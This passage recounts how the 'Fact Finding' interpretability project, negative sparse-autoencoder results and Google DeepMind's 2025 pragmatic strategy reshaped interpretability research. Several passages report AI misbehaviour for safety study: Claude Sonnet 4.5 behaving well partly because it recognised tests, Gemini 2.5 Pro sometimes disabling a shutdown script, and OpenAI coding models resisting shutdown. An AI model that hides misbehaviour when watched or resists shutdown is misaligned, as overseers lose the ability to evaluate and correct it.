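Nanda reviewed the project himself in a comment for LessWrong's annual review, in which users reassess posts about a year after publication. He wrote it around December 2024, judging by a September 2025 copy of the page that shows the comment as nine months old.

He wrote that he was not sure what to think of the project overall. He still thought that trying to reverse-engineer how a model represents facts in superposition had been a good idea at the outset. In hindsight he considered the results fairly negative, and had mostly concluded that this kind of work is "cursed" and that researchers should pursue other approaches, such as transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a small number of active features at a time. He thought this a useful conclusion, and said that moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering had been good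 for his later research.

Nanda was more positive about the circuit analysis. He called it a decent example of high-quality work and one of the studies of factual recall he trusts most, though he admitted he is biased. He thought two of its techniques were widely useful: using probes to distinguish where a model introduces information from where it only amplifies it, and deriving probes from the model's own weights. But he had seen only a few scattered examples of work building on the project and took this as a sign that it had not had much impact, though he joked that the 3Blue1Brown video was "the most important kind of impact". He also thought the project had taken much longer than it should have.

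This is the most direct evidence of the sequence's influence, and it mainly concerns one of its authors, Nanda. Even the influence on him is hard to isolate, because he says various other evidence also led him to the same conclusion. He found it harder to say whether the project had affected anyone beyond the people he mentors or manages.

### Whether reporting habits changed

*Fact Finding* has no known direct link to a change in how other researchers report negative results. Machine-learning researchers already had two workshop series devoted to such results, Insights from Negative Results in NLP and I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which both began in 2020.

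On 19 April 2024, four months after the sequence, the team's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024) introduced a collection of short write-ups that expressly included negative results. In one, the team found that a method Anthropic had proposed for reviving SAE features that never activate did worse than resetting them. In another, the team tried to train SAEs on toy models, but one type was very hard to build in the compressed form they needed, and another was too simple to be informative about language models.

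The team was now publishing the sort of toy-model failure that it had left out in December. Google DeepMind names the monthly updates of Anthropic's interpretability team as the inspiration and doesn't mention *Fact Finding*. Anthropic's updates also report disappointments. In one on its Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers looked for features in networks trained on images of handwritten digits. They had hoped to find an "elbow" in the error curve, a point after which additional features help much less, but it did not appear.

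A clearer case of readers rewarding a negative result came in March 2025, when the team put the failure in the title of its second update, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. LessWrong's moderators "curated" the post, meaning they selected it for promotion. The curation notice praises the post for reporting negative results, explaining the resulting change of direction, and seeming well calibrated about how far to change course. It does not mention the 2023 sequence.

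The 2025 update also prompted a commenter to describe experiments from 2023 in which linear probes classified well but mostly relied on spurious correlations, and the directions they found could not be used to steer a model. These results had appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, and the commenter thought in hindsight that they should have been more prominent. This was a small but documented effect of publishing the update's negative result.

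The same year, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported largely negative results in the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which announced the paper, describes the results as "now substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post. Nanda and Rajamanoharan were co-authors of the paper, so habits formed during *Fact Finding* could have carried over, but the shared authorship is the only evidence for this.

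It is just as hard to show that the failure changed how others study factual recall. Dugan and colleagues, who build layers that store facts, contrast their method with the "forensic" approach of most earlier work, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer where a trained model keeps its facts. That description fits *Fact Finding* well, and the sequence's failure would have been a good reason to build such layers instead, but this doesn't show that it was their reason.

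## The team's later turn to practical tests

The 2023 posts already contained part of the approach that the team adopted two years later. Besides advising researchers to treat the early layers as a black box, Nanda and colleagues wrote that mechanistic interpretability should be useful for downstream tasks, by which they meant answering meaningful questions about a model's behaviour, especially those relevant to safety. They took their failure as evidence against the goal of fully reverse-engineering a model. But they still hoped to reverse-engineer as much as they could and leave only some parts as black boxes, so the failure didn't make them much more pessimistic about the field's value for safety.

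The team compared the unexplained early layers to the token embedding table, which researchers use without explaining how its entries came about. The comparison works for these layers because the names of known people form a fairly small set, but calling a whole language model a lookup table from strings to predictions would explain nothing.

### Sparse autoencoders

The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. An SAE approximates a vector x from inside the model, such as the residual stream at one token, as a sum:

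x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction that the SAE has learned, and each f is a number that gives the strength of that direction in x. Researchers call these components latents. There may be tens of thousands of them or even a million, but for any one x nearly all the f's are zero. Training typically minimises

reconstruction error + λ × number of non-zero f's

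where λ sets how much accuracy to give up for a shorter sum. Nobody has to label any data or choose concepts in advance, so an SAE can turn up ones that researchers didn't think to look for.

In 2023, the team doubted that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would explain how Pythia looks up an athlete's sport. An SAE would probably have found latents for "first name is Michael", "last name is Jordan" and "plays basketball", and a very wide one might have found "is Michael Jordan". But if a layer spreads a feature over many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, any neuron in the layer can affect that feature, so researchers would still have to explain all the neurons, however few latents were active. A sport latent that appeared suddenly at one layer would have been a useful clue, but the team didn't expect one because its probes had improved smoothly from layer to layer.

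In 2024, the team instead hoped that SAEs would give an interpretable representation of any activation, which would make many other problems easier. This fits the 2023 advice to study representations. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a strategy post from December 2025, calls the team's choices that year significant tactical errors. The team had found SAE designs with a smaller reconstruction error for the same number of active latents, but it was unclear what a smaller error meant for anything else.

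### Detecting harmful requests

The March 2025 update reports a test designed to answer that question. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, they should already make possible something that simpler methods don't. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model.

The team trained classifiers on 4,046 requests, validated them on 1,014 similar ones, and then tested them on 3,850 from a different distribution. The test requests came from other collections and included kinds of disguised requests that were not in the training data. One classifier was an ordinary linear probe, which can use every dimension of the residual stream. The others could use only one or a few SAE latents.

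The team predicted that the sparse classifiers would transfer better to the new requests. It assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that SAEs would have one latent or a small group of latents for each concept. A classifier restricted to a few latents would then pick up few accidental patterns in the training data.

The opposite happened. The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new requests. A single latent couldn't fit the training data. A set of about 20 fit it and handled similar requests well, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

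The researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes did worse on the new requests than probes trained on the original activations, even though they weren't limited to a few latents, so the SAE must have discarded relevant information. The rest of the gap is harder to explain. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe combines many concepts and the SAE is working as intended, or the model may have the concept and the SAE failed to learn it.

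SAEs did help in one way, by exposing flaws in the dataset. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that some harmless requests were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. They cleaned up accidental differences like this before the main comparison. The cleanup also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on those differences, so the final scores slightly understate the SAEs' contribution. The researchers think they could have found the flaws in other ways, given more time.

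### A wider comparison

One task could have been a bad fit for SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. Three of the datasets label athletes by sport, using the same three sports as *Fact Finding*. The researchers included conditions in which they thought a small set of meaningful latents might help most: little training data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

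The experimenters tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's existing methods would improve results on ordinary, scarce and unbalanced data. For each dataset, they chose whichever of five standard methods scored best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the candidates. When data were plentiful and balanced, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, but the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or unbalanced either. Validation scores are a poor guide when labels are wrong or test data have shifted, so in those cases the experimenters compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression and found that the SAE probes did worse.

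One latent identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an ROC AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the experimenters translated the test sentences into French. The latent was largely tied to the English words rather than to the concept they express.

The study also shows how much such results depend on what SAE probes are compared with. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes that read every token of a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes read every token but standard probes only the last, the SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, compared with 2.2% when both read only the last token. When the standard probes could also read the whole prompt, the figure dropped to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from the weak comparison.

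### Whether these were fair tests of SAEs

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that such experiments don't measure what SAEs are supposed to do. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a classifier restricted to a handful of them might not transfer much better than an ordinary probe.

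The experimenters partly agree. Smith and colleagues write that they are now much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data, and Kantamneni and colleagues mention the same limitation. Nanda replied to Marks that he would have been happy if SAEs had come close, but the large gap suggested that the SAEs had missed the right concepts. The test on reconstructed activations supports him on this point, because an SAE that loses relevant information is flawed whatever one thinks of sparse classifiers.

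Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three tasks, using a language model to rank the latents by relevance. On two of the tasks, dropping the less relevant latents raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the loss caused by the shift.

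Marks also argued that some of these results should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole, since using a probe only as a classifier doesn't require understanding the model. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the update, mostly agreed and said he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general.

Nanda added that the team had not decided on the basis of the probing experiment alone. SAEs had also done poorly at removing knowledge from models and at steering (changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations). They had defects, such as missing features, and most of their successes seemed niche or contrived. His team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result. The March update likewise calls it disheartening but not enough to justify a change of direction. The team decided to give SAE research lower priority while keeping SAEs as a tool, and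 in December 2025 it announced Gemma Scope 2, a new version of its public collection.

### The strategy of December 2025

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extends the lesson from SAEs to all of the team's research. In it, Google DeepMind says the team has given up the aim of complete reverse-engineering in favour of problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence go well. It gives two main reasons. First, recent models show behaviour that is more relevant to safety, such as recognising when they are being tested, which researchers can now study directly. Second, ambitious reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress. Superposition remained unsolved, SAEs still left large errors, and models often compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes ablations hard to interpret.

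The main example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 model showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that the direction might itself contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would cause the misaligned behaviour rather than reveal it. The team doubts that this happened but says researchers should check for it.

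The team calls suppressing test recognition in today's model a proxy task, meaning an objective task that researchers can attempt now and that stands in for a longer-term goal. Here the goal is to evaluate future models reliably. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had come closer to that goal. The team warns against optimising too hard for the proxy. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly and still miss strategic deception.

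Proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one project, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. In another, SAE latents appeared to show whether a model recognised an entity. Steering with these latents could make the model invent facts about unknown entities, or say it didn't know the answer to simple questions. The second project is close to the work on factual recall that the 2023 posts recommended, since it explains something about how a model uses its knowledge without explaining how it looks up facts.

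Another rule is to try simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was trying to reconcile conflicting instructions to finish its maths problems and to allow the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This result makes the explanation persuasive, because written reasoning alone can be misleading. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, cites research on this problem and concludes that deeper mechanistic checks are needed. However, a later study by another group found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

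For projects driven by curiosity, the team recommends exploring for a fixed period, after which researchers should find a proxy task to validate their insights or move on. The team aims to keep its own exploration to two weeks. *Fact Finding* also began with a two-week sprint but grew to six to seven person-months. Nanda and Rajamanoharan, two of its authors, contributed throughout, so if they did most of the work, the project took roughly three months or more.

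The new rule might not have ended the project after the sprint. Researchers can continue if they see signs of progress, and a successful prediction counts as a proxy task. *Fact Finding* made many predictions, but most were about neurons and layers, and the team now wants validation that isn't phrased purely in terms of interpretability concepts. The rule would probably have led the team to ask much earlier what anyone could do with a neuron-level explanation of the lookup.

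### Objections to the new strategy

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, commented under the Google DeepMind post that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. He worried that judging research by its expected impact within about ten years steers people away from such work. Rohin Shah, a co-author of *Fact Finding*, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental approaches, and that these can greatly reduce the risks from AI.

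Ngo and Shah disagree partly about what counts as success. Ngo wants principled methods that researchers can know will work before they have to rely on them. Shah thinks methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody can be sure beforehand. Ngo also suspected that work on suppressing models' ability to recognize tests might drift from making models safer to producing evidence that persuades politicians and company leaders.

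The strategy post concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and says that team members disagree about how much of it to do. It argues only that the field already does too much of it, because researchers enjoy it. The post also gives a good counterexample to strict time limits. Researchers supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic spent a month or two asking what a model's "Assistant" character is before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. The post admits that they might have made no progress if they had started by looking for a proxy task. It attributes the success of Lindsey's team to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

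Dan Hendrycks, another AI safety researcher, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly but called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". His scepticism wasn't hindsight, since he had left interpretability out of a 2021 survey of safety problems. He blamed interpretability's long dominance on the community's admiration for a few prominent researchers. One reader replied that a few people's work really can matter far more than everyone else's. But the team could hardly have run the tests that changed its view of SAEs much before 2024, because interest in using SAEs on language models only took off in late 2023. The team now admits it could have run them earlier in 2024.

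Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gave the most direct defence of reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, and reverse-engineering to using a proper debugger, which can expose several false assumptions at once. He also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

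Gao argues that ambitious work can get objective feedback. Researchers can replace everything outside a proposed circuit with averages and measure how much of the behaviour remains. He reports large improvements by this kind of standard. In 2022, a well-known circuit for a simple language task needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLP layers unexplained. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

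However, Gao's team gets these circuits by training new models to be sparse, and it remains a guess that the technique will extend to existing ones. The results also don't answer the memorisation argument from *Fact Finding*, which concerns tasks that have no general rule. A model with fewer connections still has to store which athlete plays which sport. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible. A commenter objected that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that a less complete version of the goal would be hard to distinguish from pragmatic interpretability.

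*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) replies to both sides. It argues that each is partly right and credits the pragmatic side with grounding its work in real behaviour and data. Ambitious work has continued alongside the new approach. In January 2026, *AlgZoo* presented a set of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet explained, and in June 2026 researchers reported on a workshop about using statistical physics for ambitious interpretability.

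### How far *Fact Finding* caused the change

Nanda's later review lists *Fact Finding* among several reasons for moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and this is the best evidence that it contributed to the shift. The timing also fits, since the team had already drawn a similar lesson in the 2023 posts.

But the two 2025 posts don't name *Fact Finding* as a reason. The March post concentrates on SAEs. The December post treats them as one case study among several, and says the strongest argument for the new approach is that it seems impactful. It also thanks several people for influencing the team's thinking, including Marks and Lawrence Chan, who had commented on *Fact Finding*. In September 2025, the Alignment Forum page for Nanda and colleagues' first post displayed five posts that linked to it. The March post wasn't among them, but one of the five shows that a single direction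 controls whether a model refuses a request. The December post uses that research as an example of a mechanistic claim with a testable prediction, though the refusal post's link to *Fact Finding* doesn't show that one led to the other.

The sequence of events also suggests that *Fact Finding* played a limited role in this turn. After it, the team stopped trying to explain the lookup neuron by neuron but did not immediately start judging its work by practical tasks. It spent much of the following year on SAEs, and Nanda later described the original hopes for them as very ambitious, ideally including a complete decomposition of a model's activations. *Fact Finding* therefore probably helped turn the team from mechanisms to representations, while the disappointing SAE results did more to turn it towards practical tests. Those results would probably have changed the team's approach even without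 *Fact Finding*.
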